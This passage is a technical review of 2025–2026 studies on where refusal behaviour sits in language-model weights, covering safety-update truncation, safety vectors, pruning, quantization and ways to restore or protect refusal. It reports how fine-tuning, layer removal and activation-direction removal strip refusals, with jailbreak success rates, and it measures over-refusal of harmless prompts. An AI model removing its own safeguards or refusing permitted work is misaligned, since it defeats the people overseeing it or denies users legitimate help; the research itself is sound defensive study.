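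The same may apply to safety training. Refusal could dominate the strongest directions of the update if a developer trains a model on little except refusals, but it could fall in weaker directions if refusals are a small part of a large and varied post-training set. Sun and Troitskii caution that their procedure could in principle remove safety alignment if alignment is separable in the same way as a shortcut. They did not test this, and they list safety-related fine-tuning as future work.

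### Truncating a safety update

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran part of that test in *LoX*. They gave LLaMA-2-7B safety training with DPO on 65,600 examples, then rebuilt the model with only the strongest directions of the update. They needed six directions per matrix, out of 4,096 in most matrices, to keep the success rate of harmful requests within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's.

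Nearly the whole tail of this model's safety update was unnecessary for resisting plain harmful requests. This is strong evidence that refusal doesn't always sit in the weakest directions of the update, and it fits the prediction for training with a single main purpose. The result doesn't show that the six directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that the strongest directions of alignment updates amplified useful and harmful fine-tuning alike. The result also doesn't cover released chat models, whose updates mix safety training with a lot of other training. The search used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have passed.

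The missing experiment would first check that the weights of a released chat model and its true base model are closely related, then apply the truncation to the pair. It would remove tails holding, for example, 1%, 10%, 30% and 60% of the update's energy, and compare each removal with three other edits.

| Edit to ΔW | What the comparison separates |
|---|---|
| Remove the tail | The edit under test |
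| Shrink the whole update to the same size | Losing the tail from moving back towards the base model |
| Remove the same energy from the strongest directions | Weak directions from strong ones |
| Remove the same energy from randomly chosen directions | The ordering from the amount removed |

If the tail holds 30% of the energy, for example, the matching version multiplies the whole update by √0.7, or about 0.84. Each version would then be tested on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous, mathematics, and instruction following.

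Refusal would plausibly be stored in the tail if removing the tail made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests than shrinking the whole update did, while its other abilities and its answers to harmless requests stayed about the same. If both edits had the same effect, the drop in refusals would come from weakening alignment training in general.

Either result would concern the tail of ΔW, whereas the proposal by Staats and colleagues concerns the small singular directions of W. The same prompts could also test that proposal, with subtracting ΔWP alone as the control that the BoolQ experiment lacked.

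## 2025 and 2026: the search for weight directions specific to safety

Six strong directions per matrix were enough to make one safety-trained Llama 2 model refuse plain harmful requests, but those directions may also affect much of its other behavior. In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for directions specific to safety, which would change how a model handles harmful requests and hardly anything else. Few groups recorded whether the directions they found were strong or weak, so their results are only partial evidence on whether alignment is stored in low-magnitude directions.

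### Strengthening the top of a safety update

Perin and colleagues, who found the six directions, used them to make safety training harder to undo. Their method, LoX, takes the part of the safety update that lies along those directions, multiplies it by 1.25 and adds it to the aligned model. When they then fine-tuned the model on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, 7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 52% without LoX. After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, 9% succeeded with LoX and 63% without it. The model could still learn new tasks. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it scored 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without LoX.

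Strengthening the whole update gave less protection and made the model produce nonsense sooner. Perin and colleagues suspect that noise in the weakest directions is the cause. But with the same multiplier, strengthening the whole update also changes the weights more, which could break the model regardless of what the weakest directions contain. A comparison that kept the total change in the weights equal would distinguish between the two explanations.

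### Restoring safety with part of a safety vector

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (*LSSF*, 2026) tried to repair chat models that had lost their refusals during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a copy of a safe model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's to get a safety vector, δ. Adding all of δ to a damaged model can restore refusals but also harms other abilities, so they wanted to add only the part that matters for safety.

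To find that part, they ran the safe model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and applied singular value decomposition to each layer's standardised outputs. They kept the r strongest output directions, which form the columns of a matrix U, and projected the safety vector onto them:

δ′ = UUᵀδ

They chose r separately for each matrix by an entropy rule. If pᵢ is the share of the output's energy in direction i, they keep directions until

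(−Σᵢ≤ᵣ pᵢ log pᵢ) / (−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) > η

where η is a threshold they set. This rule tends to keep more of the weak directions than a rule based on energy. Suppose three directions hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the energy. The first contributes 31% of the entropy and the first two together 71%, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps all three, even though two already hold 90% of the energy.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on Yahoo Answers, a question-sorting task, with harmful examples mixed in. RESTA is an earlier method that randomly drops some of the safety vector's entries before adding it. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give refusal rates on sets of harmful questions.

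| Repair | Task accuracy | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 4 | 49 | 12 |
| RESTA | 25 | 33 | 86 | 62 |
| LSSF | 64 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

Another experiment separates the useful and harmful parts of a safety update more directly. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further to refuse jailbreaks. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0 and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the projected part of that update to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate, with scores of 81.9 for following instructions and 68.5 for reasoning. The discarded part evidently caused the damage and was unnecessary for these refusals. The tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the repaired models may refuse too much.

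LSSF keeps the strongest directions of the safe model's outputs, which may differ from the strongest directions of the safety vector δ. Its results therefore don't show whether the useful part of δ came from its strongest directions or from its tail. For example, suppose δ = diag(3, 1) and the model's outputs on refusals are strongest along the second direction. Projecting δ onto that direction gives diag(0, 1), which keeps the weak part of δ and drops the strong part.

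The kept part was also not very small. Without amplifying the leading directions, refusal approached 100% only when η was above 0.8. At η = 0.9, the shares of directions kept in two attention matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one matrix kept over 30% of its directions. Zhou and colleagues could lower η to 0.5, but only by amplifying the leading directions. They did not test the weakest output directions or an equal number of random ones.

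The safety vector is derived from breaking a safe model with harmful examples, not from the training that first made it safe. Those examples came from the same dataset as the ones mixed into the later fine-tuning, so adding the vector may largely reverse one known kind of damage. Wei and colleagues froze safety-critical weights and found that fine-tuning can end refusal without changing the weights refusal originally depended on.

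### Singular directions chosen by what they do

Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, worked with the singular directions of W itself, so their approach is closer to the proposal by Staats and colleagues. They wanted to add safety training to a chat model without lowering its other scores, by starting that training in directions that matter only for safety.

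They first found the 128 strongest output directions of each layer on safe answers to harmful requests, and did the same for ordinary instructions. For each output vector uᵢ of W, they then calculated

scoreᵢ = ‖Uₛᵀuᵢ‖² − ‖Uₒᵀuᵢ‖²

where the columns of Uₛ are the directions from the safety data and those of Uₒ are the directions from the ordinary data. A vector that lies entirely within the safety directions and has no overlap with the ordinary ones scores 1, while one that lies within both scores 0. In most runs, they chose the 128 highest-scoring directions of each matrix and used them to initialise a LoRA adapter.

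The score does not include the singular value σᵢ, so a weak direction can rank above a strong one. Strong directions probably overlap more with both sets of outputs, and the subtraction would then lower their scores. Gu and colleagues do not report where the chosen directions fall in the spectrum, so their results do not show whether safety directions lie mostly at its top, middle or bottom.

They compared their choice with others, using two methods of safety training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, attack success is a percentage averaged over seven conditions, and utility is the average of four scores, including willingness to answer harmless questions.

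| Starting directions | ReFAT, attack success | ReFAT, utility | CAT, attack success | CAT, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.3 | 80.5 | 19.1 | 56.6 |
| Highest safety-minus-utility score | 9.7 | 82.2 | 10.2 | 76.8 |
| Highest safety score alone | 10.6 | 81.3 | 15.6 | 75.6 |
| Largest singular values | 10.5 | 81.4 | 15.8 | 76.1 |
| Random singular directions | 10.6 | 80.9 | 15.8 | 76.4 |

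The chosen directions did best throughout, but random ones came close. With CAT, random directions recovered nearly all of the 20-point gain in utility over ordinary LoRA, so most of that gain must come from the form of the adapter rather than the choice of directions. The choice seems to matter more for CAT's resistance to attack, but the figures for the largest and the random directions are identical in all seven conditions, which suggests a copying error. No run used the smallest singular values.

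The choice of directions also depended on the calibration data. When Gu and colleagues added a second set of harmful requests, only 60% of the top directions stayed the same. Training from the new set of directions worked about as well, with 9.9% attack success and a utility of 81.8. Safety training can evidently start from many different sets of directions, which makes it hard to argue that safety belongs in any one of them.

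### Updates that avoid the strongest directions

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, measured where refusal training changed the weights. They fine-tuned chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, using either LoRA or all the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Training all the weights stopped nearly every attack but reduced the MMLU score to 9.3. The researchers read the answers and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests, so the low score partly reflects refusals rather than lost knowledge.

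Mou and colleagues then compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. In the matrices with the most overlap, the largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a separate subspace, where it can't interfere with the model's other abilities.

Two random directions with 4,096 components typically have a similarity of about 0.016, but the largest similarity among the thousands of pairs in a whole model would be about 0.06. The LoRA update therefore overlapped with the strongest directions little more than a random update would, but this does not mean it was concentrated in the weakest ones.

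An update that avoids the strong directions of the original weights can still be strong itself. If W₀ = diag(10, 5, 0.1) and training adds 6 to the last entry, the update is at right angles to the two strongest directions of W₀. But the result is diag(10, 5, 6.1), so the updated direction becomes the second strongest, and truncating the weakest direction would leave it in place. LoRA is prone to this because it concentrates its changes in a few directions, and in most layers its updates were larger than those from full fine-tuning.

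Some evidence suggests that the content of the training data affects which weight directions an update changes. Mou and colleagues compared LoRA updates in one model. The finance and code updates, each trained on 4,000 examples, overlapped more with the original model's strongest directions than the safety update did, and lowered general scores more. Repeated runs would show whether these differences exceed the variation between runs.

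### Directions that help everything

The main opposing result comes from Ponkshe and colleagues, who asked whether the strongest directions of an alignment update affect safety more than other behaviour. They used released base and chat versions of five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 in three sizes. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base weights from the chat weights and found the strongest output directions of the difference.

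They then fine-tuned the chat models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting update that lay along a chosen share of the alignment directions. As a control, they kept the part that lay along the same number of randomly chosen singular directions. Both parts had about the same energy, so the size of the change can't explain a difference in behaviour.

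In Llama 2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the strongest quarter of the alignment directions produced 36% of that increase (a score of 2.34), while keeping a random quarter produced 10% (a score of 1.91). The table shows the same calculation for all five models, based on the rounded scores in the paper.

| Model | Maths gain kept, strongest quarter | Maths gain kept, random quarter | Harm increase kept, strongest quarter | Harm increase kept, random quarter |
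|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

The strongest alignment directions made harmful training more effective in every model and mathematics training more effective in four of the five. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are powerful in general, and that safety shares them with ordinary learning. The two effects are less alike than they suggest, because in the three largest models the strongest quarter of directions had a bigger advantage over a random quarter for harmful training than for mathematics training. But mathematics accuracy rose by only 7 to 11 points in those models, so a one-point rounding difference changes the share of that gain by about 10 percentage points.

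A filtering test supports their conclusion. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, but it lowered mathematical ability more. A defence that relied on these directions to block harmful training would have blocked useful training too.

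Their other comparisons are harder to interpret. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped with each other more than either did with the alignment update, which seems odd if harmful training reverses alignment. The training procedure may explain some of this, because both updates started from the same chat model and used the same optimiser settings, while the developers produced the alignment update in a separate and much larger training run. Training on other text with the same settings would show how much of the overlap comes from the procedure.

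Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models on safe answers alone, to get an update more specific to safety. In Llama 2 7B, this lowered the harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, still far above the released chat model's 1.74. Because the update improved safety so little, it is poorly suited to a search for safety directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces. Two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if harmless prompts all lie near −1 on a line and harmful ones near +1 on the same line, a threshold at 0 separates them. Wei and colleagues' classifiers did separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who stopped models from refusing by removing a single activation direction.

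Ponkshe and colleagues filtered later updates but never removed the weak part of the alignment update itself, so their experiments provide little evidence about the tail.

### Moving whole matrices between models

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the layers and types of weight matrix involved in refusal. They replaced selected matrices in a model without safety training with the matching ones from a safety-trained model of the same design, then counted refusals. They used two pairs of models, one with a 28-layer Qwen design and one with a 32-layer Llama design. For each test, they kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

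Feed-forward matrices transferred far more refusal than attention matrices. In the first tests, with 30 prompts each, the Qwen hybrid with new feed-forward matrices refused 19, 17 and 27 prompts, while the hybrid with new attention matrices refused 5, 2 and 10. In a larger test on the same pair, the feed-forward hybrid refused 61 of 100 prompts and the attention hybrid refused 8. The feed-forward hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid, so the transplant transferred excessive caution too.

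Part of this difference may come from the number of weights moved. Feed-forward matrices hold about seven times as many weights as attention matrices in this Qwen design and about four times as many in the Llama one. Zong and colleagues did not match the number of weights or the size of the change. Moving equally large parts of each update would show whether feed-forward matrices contribute more to refusal for their size.

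Within the feed-forward matrices, the researchers moved four layers at a time, adding at each step the block that produced the most refusals. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, though the evidence for these layers is strong in some searches and weak in others. In the Llama pair, these layers produced only two, zero and one refusals out of 30, so in one search the researchers chose them using a tie-break that counted other safe answers. In the larger test on the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23.

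The complete safety-trained model refused all 100 prompts by construction, while the two hybrids refused 61 and 8, so at least 31 refusals needed both kinds of matrix. Adding safety-trained blocks could also reduce refusal. On one set of 30 prompts, the Qwen hybrid refused 24 with six feed-forward blocks replaced and 19 with all seven. The six blocks were chosen using those same prompts, which favours the partial transplant, and in the larger test the drop was only from 64 to 61. Even so, moving or deleting one part at a time can misrepresent what that part does in combination with the others.

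These experiments locate refusal by layer and component, but not by magnitude. Transplanting a matrix moves all its singular directions, from the strongest to the weakest, so the result would be the same whether refusal in layers 8 to 11 depended entirely on the top tenth of the update or entirely on the bottom tenth. Transplanting only the strongest or weakest part of the update in those layers would distinguish the two cases.

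### Comparing the top, middle and bottom of the spectrum

A decisive comparison would remove the same number of directions from different parts of the spectrum in one aligned model. In a matrix with 4,096 singular directions, it could remove the strongest 410 in one version, 410 from the middle in another, the weakest 410 in a third, and a random 410 in a control. Staats and colleagues used much the same design on BERT. For an aligned model, each version would also need tests of refusal, on both harmful and harmless requests, alongside tests of general ability.

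If refusal depends especially on small singular directions, removing the weakest group should reduce refusal of harmful requests more than removing the middle group does, while ability stays about the same. If removing the strongest group greatly reduced both refusal and ability, that would show only that most of the model's behavior depends on those directions. Removing equal numbers of directions changes the matrix by different amounts, so each version would also need to be compared with a model whose matrix was changed by the same amount using random noise.

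The base model would again be a control. Because the parts of a model interact, researchers should also run the reverse test, removing all the groups and then restoring only one at a time.

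## 2025 and 2026: what pruning does to refusal, and how refusal has been kept or restored

People who compress a chat model usually remove layers, channels or single weights rather than singular directions. The effect on refusal matters in practice wherever alignment is stored in the weights. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, some pruned models refused far fewer harmful requests than before, while others refused more. Much of the difference comes from what the selection rule removed, which text it used for calibration and any retraining that followed.

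### Removing layers from small chat models

Dhoka and colleagues pruned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B. They removed the blocks that changed their input least, as measured by one minus the cosine similarity between a block's input and output. Llama and OLMo each lost 2 of their 16 blocks, SmolLM2 lost 4 of 24, and Qwen lost 7 of 28. Across the four models, these cuts lowered the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%.

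Layer removal doesn't target low-magnitude weights or directions, so the drop shows only how much refusal a small model can lose to a common kind of compression. Each rate comes from 100 prompts and could be off by up to ten points, but the error ranges before and after pruning are far apart.

### Retraining with and without safety examples

Developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly to repair it. For this step, Dhoka and colleagues prepared six sets of up to 1,000 examples each, covering structured output, tool use, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general tasks. The safety set mixed harmful prompts with harmless instructions. The unpruned model wrote the target answers, so the pruned model learned to imitate the unpruned one, including any tendency to refuse too often.

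They trained small adapters on one million tokens. One version divided the tokens equally among the datasets. In another, a planner used short trial runs to predict which datasets would help most, and for Qwen it allocated no tokens to the safety dataset.

| Model | Version | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pruned, retrained with equal shares | about 99% | 59% |
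| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pruned, retrained without safety examples | 50% | 6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Pruned, retrained with equal shares | 75% | 21% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Pruned, retrained on a planned mixture | 43% | 8% |

(The 99% follows from the combined safety score and the rate for harmless prompts.) The combined score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. It barely changes, from 73% for the original Qwen to 72% for the version retrained without safety examples, because refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 97% to 50% while answers to harmless ones rose from 49% to 94%.

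Refusals of unsafe and harmless prompts both fell, probably for different reasons. Pruning had already cut Qwen's refusal of unsafe prompts to 51% at most, and the retraining contained nothing to restore those refusals. The other five sets consisted of ordinary tasks, mostly with useful answers, which would make a model more likely to answer almost anything. Judging by its combined score, the pruned Qwen had refused more than 10% of the harmless prompts before retraining. It refused 6% afterwards.

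A measure from signal detection theory can separate a general readiness to answer from a loss of the ability to recognise harm. Suppose each prompt produces a danger score inside the model, and the model refuses when the score passes a threshold. If the scores for harmless and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

d′ = z(share of unsafe prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

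where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p below it. Moving the threshold changes both refusal rates but leaves d′ the same. For the original Qwen, d′ is about 1.9. For the version retrained without safety examples it is about 1.6, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 prompts of each kind. Most of the change therefore looks like a move of the threshold. The model answered more of everything, and it lost little if any of its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

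A small share of safety examples may be enough. Dhoka and colleagues also divided the tokens in proportion to how much each ability had suffered. In Qwen, safety had suffered least, so it probably got only about a twentieth of the tokens. This version refused 9% of the harmless prompts and, by its combined score, about two-thirds of the unsafe ones. That gives a d′ of 1.8.

Refusal was also among the easier abilities to restore. With equal shares, all four models regained at least 96% of their original combined safety score, but only 15% to 38% of their original mathematics score. Most of the Llama and Qwen runs fitted on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Training Qwen more than four times as long raised its mathematics score further, but it still refused 52% of harmless prompts because it was learning to do so from the unpruned model's answers.

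### Pruning that made models refuse more

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* tries to remove the weights behind unsafe answers. The researchers calculated each weight's Wanda score twice, once while the model wrote unsafe answers and once while it wrote safe ones, and divided the first by the second. The weight's size appears in both scores, so it cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio therefore measures how much stronger the weight's input is during unsafe answers. This means the method has almost nothing to do with low magnitude, even though Wanda normally favours removing small weights.

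They removed weights in steps, recalculating the scores each time, until about 3% of the model was gone. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The table shows what else changed, including the quality of ordinary conversation, scored out of ten.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
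| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, stored in 8 bits | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Mistral-7B's refusals of harmless prompts doubled, so part of the gain came from a lower threshold for refusing. But its d′ also rose from about 0.9 to 1.6, which means it separated harmful from harmless prompts better than before. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different benchmarks, but those benchmarks were the same before and after pruning.

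How the weights were removed mattered as much as how many were removed. When the researchers cut 3% of the weights evenly in one pass, the conversation score collapsed to 2.70 and 11.2% of answers to harmful requests were still unsafe. Stepwise pruning of Mistral-7B took under eight minutes with a simple search and 41 minutes with the more thorough search used for the results in the table. Both searches needed 18 GB of memory.

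Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed far less. They looked for weights that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and two larger Qwen2.5 models. For the Llama model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights.

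The pruned models refused more and gave much less harmful help under most of the attacks tested. They also stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Llama's harmfulness score after this fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30 without the pruning and 0.04 with it. The largest Qwen model benefited less, scoring 0.22 without the pruning and 0.15 with it. The pruned models followed ordinary instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless questions about money.

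As a control, Orgad and colleagues drew a random set of weights from each weight matrix, with the same number of weights and nearly the same distribution of magnitudes as the set they had deleted. Removing the random set changed neither the harmfulness of the model's answers nor its performance on ordinary tests, so weight magnitude can't explain the effect of deleting the original set. They did not report whether the weights in the original set were large or small.

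Alignment training seems to have made these weights easier to isolate. Reducing harmful answers damaged general ability more in the base models than in their aligned versions. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through its stages of training and found that, with refusal disabled, the separation between harmful answers and general ability appeared only from preference training onwards. They acknowledge that more training of any kind might have had this effect. Preference training with randomly swapped labels, the control Altaf used when studying the shape of updates, would help to settle this.

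### What the calibration text protects

In both of those studies, the researchers chose weights by their role in harmful answers. Ordinary compression doesn't select weights this way, but its calibration text can have a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of two chat models. They ran Wanda with two calibration sets, one of harmful requests and refusals and one of ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew no refusal phrase, both for plain requests and for requests with an added string designed to prevent refusal.

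| Model | Pruning | Plain requests | With attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | 16 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | By weight size | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 4 | 13 |

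Calibrating on refusals reduced the damage in both models, most clearly under attack, as one would expect if ordinary text makes the weights behind refusal look unimportant. Llama 2 lost only a few points on three of five general tests and gained four on another. But the calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, which may exaggerate the benefit.

The most alarming figure in the table, 60% after pruning by size, calls for caution because Chhabra and Khalili sent the plain requests without the markers that normally surround a user's message in Llama 2's chat format. When they included the markers and sampled five answers per request, 1% of the size-pruned model's answers lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 0.6% of the unpruned model's. Nonsense would have counted as a failure to refuse, so nearly all of the size-pruned model's answers must have contained a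 refusal.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends mainly on small individual weights. Llama 2 lost the half of its weights with the smallest magnitudes and still refused almost everything in its normal format. Its refusals became more fragile outside that format, though, and magnitude pruning hurt its general abilities more than Wanda did. Magnitude pruning also damaged Llama 3 so badly that Chhabra and Khalili left it out.

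### SVD compression and the original warning

No published experiment appears to have directly tested the original warning by Staats and colleagues. This would mean removing the directions with small singular values from an aligned chat model and then measuring how often it refuses harmful requests.

In the closest study, *Decomposed Trust* (2025), Asante, Chowdhury and Li compressed Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5-7B with plain SVD, the Fisher-weighted version that Hsu and colleagues introduced, and a more recent method. They compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 before compression but compressed only the base version, which has had no alignment training.

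In these tests, the compressed models were more likely to reveal personal details mentioned earlier in a conversation and treated groups less fairly, but they were generally more resistant to misleading changes in the input. Their moral judgments became less accurate but partly recovered when the prompt contained worked examples, so some of the loss came from how the models handled the question. Deciding whether an action is wrong is a different skill from refusing to help with it.

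Asante and colleagues removed much more than the weakest tenth of directions. They kept enough of the strongest directions to make up 70%, 50% or 30% of the sum of the singular values. If the singular values fell in a straight line from the largest to zero, keeping 70% of their sum would mean keeping the strongest 45% of directions. Even with a chat model, a cut that large would not show what the weakest directions contribute.

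### Pruning compared with quantization

As in the 2024 studies, quantization to 8 bits did little harm to refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, the 8-bit version of Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 20.7% of harmful requests, compared with 22.8% for the original, and refused 21.0% of harmless ones, compared with 22.7%. The 8-bit version also had a slightly higher conversation score. These figures don't cover harsher quantization to 3 or 4 bits.

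### Repairing the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili examined models' internal activity to find out why quantization harms refusal less than pruning does. They subtracted a model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gives a direction that controls refusal. This direction had a cosine similarity with the original of at least 0.99 in quantized models, compared with 0.34 to 0.90 in pruned models. They conclude that the shift explains the loss of safety.

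Their results do not fit this well. In both Llama models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions, yet left the model safer. They also chose the most effective direction separately in each model, often from a different layer or position in the prompt, so some of the low similarities come from comparing directions from different places.

Their repair still works to a degree. It slightly strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model, with no further training. In Llama 2 calibrated on ordinary instructions, the attack string's success rate fell from 24% to about 14%. In the version pruned by weight size, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 60% to about 48%. No general test score changed by more than two points. The repair makes the edited layer less sparse, which loses a little of the compression,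 and Chhabra and Khalili did not check whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests.

### Protecting refusal while pruning

Patel and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of refusal during pruning. They built on probe pruning, which runs a small sample of each batch of prompts a few layers ahead and drops the channels that look least useful for that batch. Their version, alignment-aware probe pruning, also records how active each channel tends to be on harmful and harmless prompts. When a new batch looks more like the harmful record, the method first keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels, and then chooses the rest in the usual way.

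With 30% of the targeted channels removed, one model refused 57% of prompts under the new rule, compared with 38% under plain probe pruning and 32% after random pruning. In the other two models, the new rule raised refusal by 37% and 13% relative to plain probe pruning. (The paper gives the same name to two of its three models, so it is unclear which gain belongs to which.)

The new rule also kept pruned models closer to the unpruned model's decisions on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing everything. Pruned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat agreed with the unpruned model 74% of the time with the rule and 62% without it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 86% and 82%. But these scores count every decision by the unpruned model as correct, and Patel and colleagues don't report its refusal rate, so it is unknown how much refusal is still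 lost.

The savings in computation were moderate. Llama 2 needed 10.3 billion operations per token to keep a refusal rate of 50%. An unpruned model of this size needs 13 to 14 billion, counting two operations per weight.

This method suits a developer who controls how the model runs. Someone who only wants a smaller file can use simpler measures, such as including refusals in the calibration text and a modest share of safety examples in the retraining data. If the model has already stopped refusing, Zhou and colleagues describe a way to add back part of a safety vector, although they tested it on damage from fine-tuning, not pruning.

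### Making refusal depend on more of the model

A developer can also try to protect refusal before anyone compresses the model. *Addition by Subtraction* starts from the finding that a few neurons can account for much of a chat model's refusal behaviour. Its training procedure freezes those neurons and gradually switches them off, most important first, while using DPO to train the rest of the network to refuse without them. It then switches them all back on, so the model keeps its original means of refusing and gains new ones.

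The researchers tested four models by pruning the neurons that mattered most for refusal, which they identified again after the training. The table shows how harmful the pruned models' answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the percentage of 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that each unpruned model refused.

| Model | Harmfulness after targeted pruning | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
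| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 3 → 1 |

Tripling the amount of targeted pruning raised the new scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The training also lowered average success rates for ten kinds of rewritten harmful request that it had not included, from 42–69% to 13–33%.

In tests on Gemma, most of the reduction in harmfulness came from switching off the safety neurons in particular. DPO training lowered harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.23 when these neurons were switched off gradually, and to 0.38 when they were switched off all at once. The same training lowered it only to 0.50 with random neurons switched off and to 0.52 with none switched off.

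The training used 1,000 preference pairs about safety and 1,000 harmless instructions. DPO has to keep a frozen copy of the model in memory alongside the one being trained. Changes in MMLU scores ranged from −3.2 to +0.7 points, and the largest loss on any of the five general tests was 3.7 points. The figures for refusals of harmless prompts may look better than they should, because 150 of the training examples came from the same collection as the test prompts.

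None of these tests involved ordinary compression. A model whose refusal no longer depends on a few neurons should be less likely to lose it when Wanda or layer removal affects those neurons. But both methods also damage the model more generally, and spreading refusal more widely would not prevent that. Compressing the original and retrained models in the same way and counting refusals in both would test whether the retraining helps.

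### A worked check for a compressed model

Suppose a developer has compressed a chat model and wants to know whether it still refuses what it should. A reasonable minimum is 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, with many of the harmless ones sounding dangerous. The original and compressed models should get the same prompts in their normal chat format, with the same length limit and no random sampling. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each reply then sorts them into refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and nonsense. The counts might look like this.

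| Prompts | Original refused | Compressed refused | Stopped refusing | Started refusing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful | 184 (92%) | 150 (75%) | 40 | 6 | −17 points (±6) |
| 200 harmless | 12 (6%) | 10 (5%) | 6 | 4 | −1 point (±3) |

For a single rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives ±4 points for 92% and ±6 for 75%. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If none of 200 replies is harmful, for example, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

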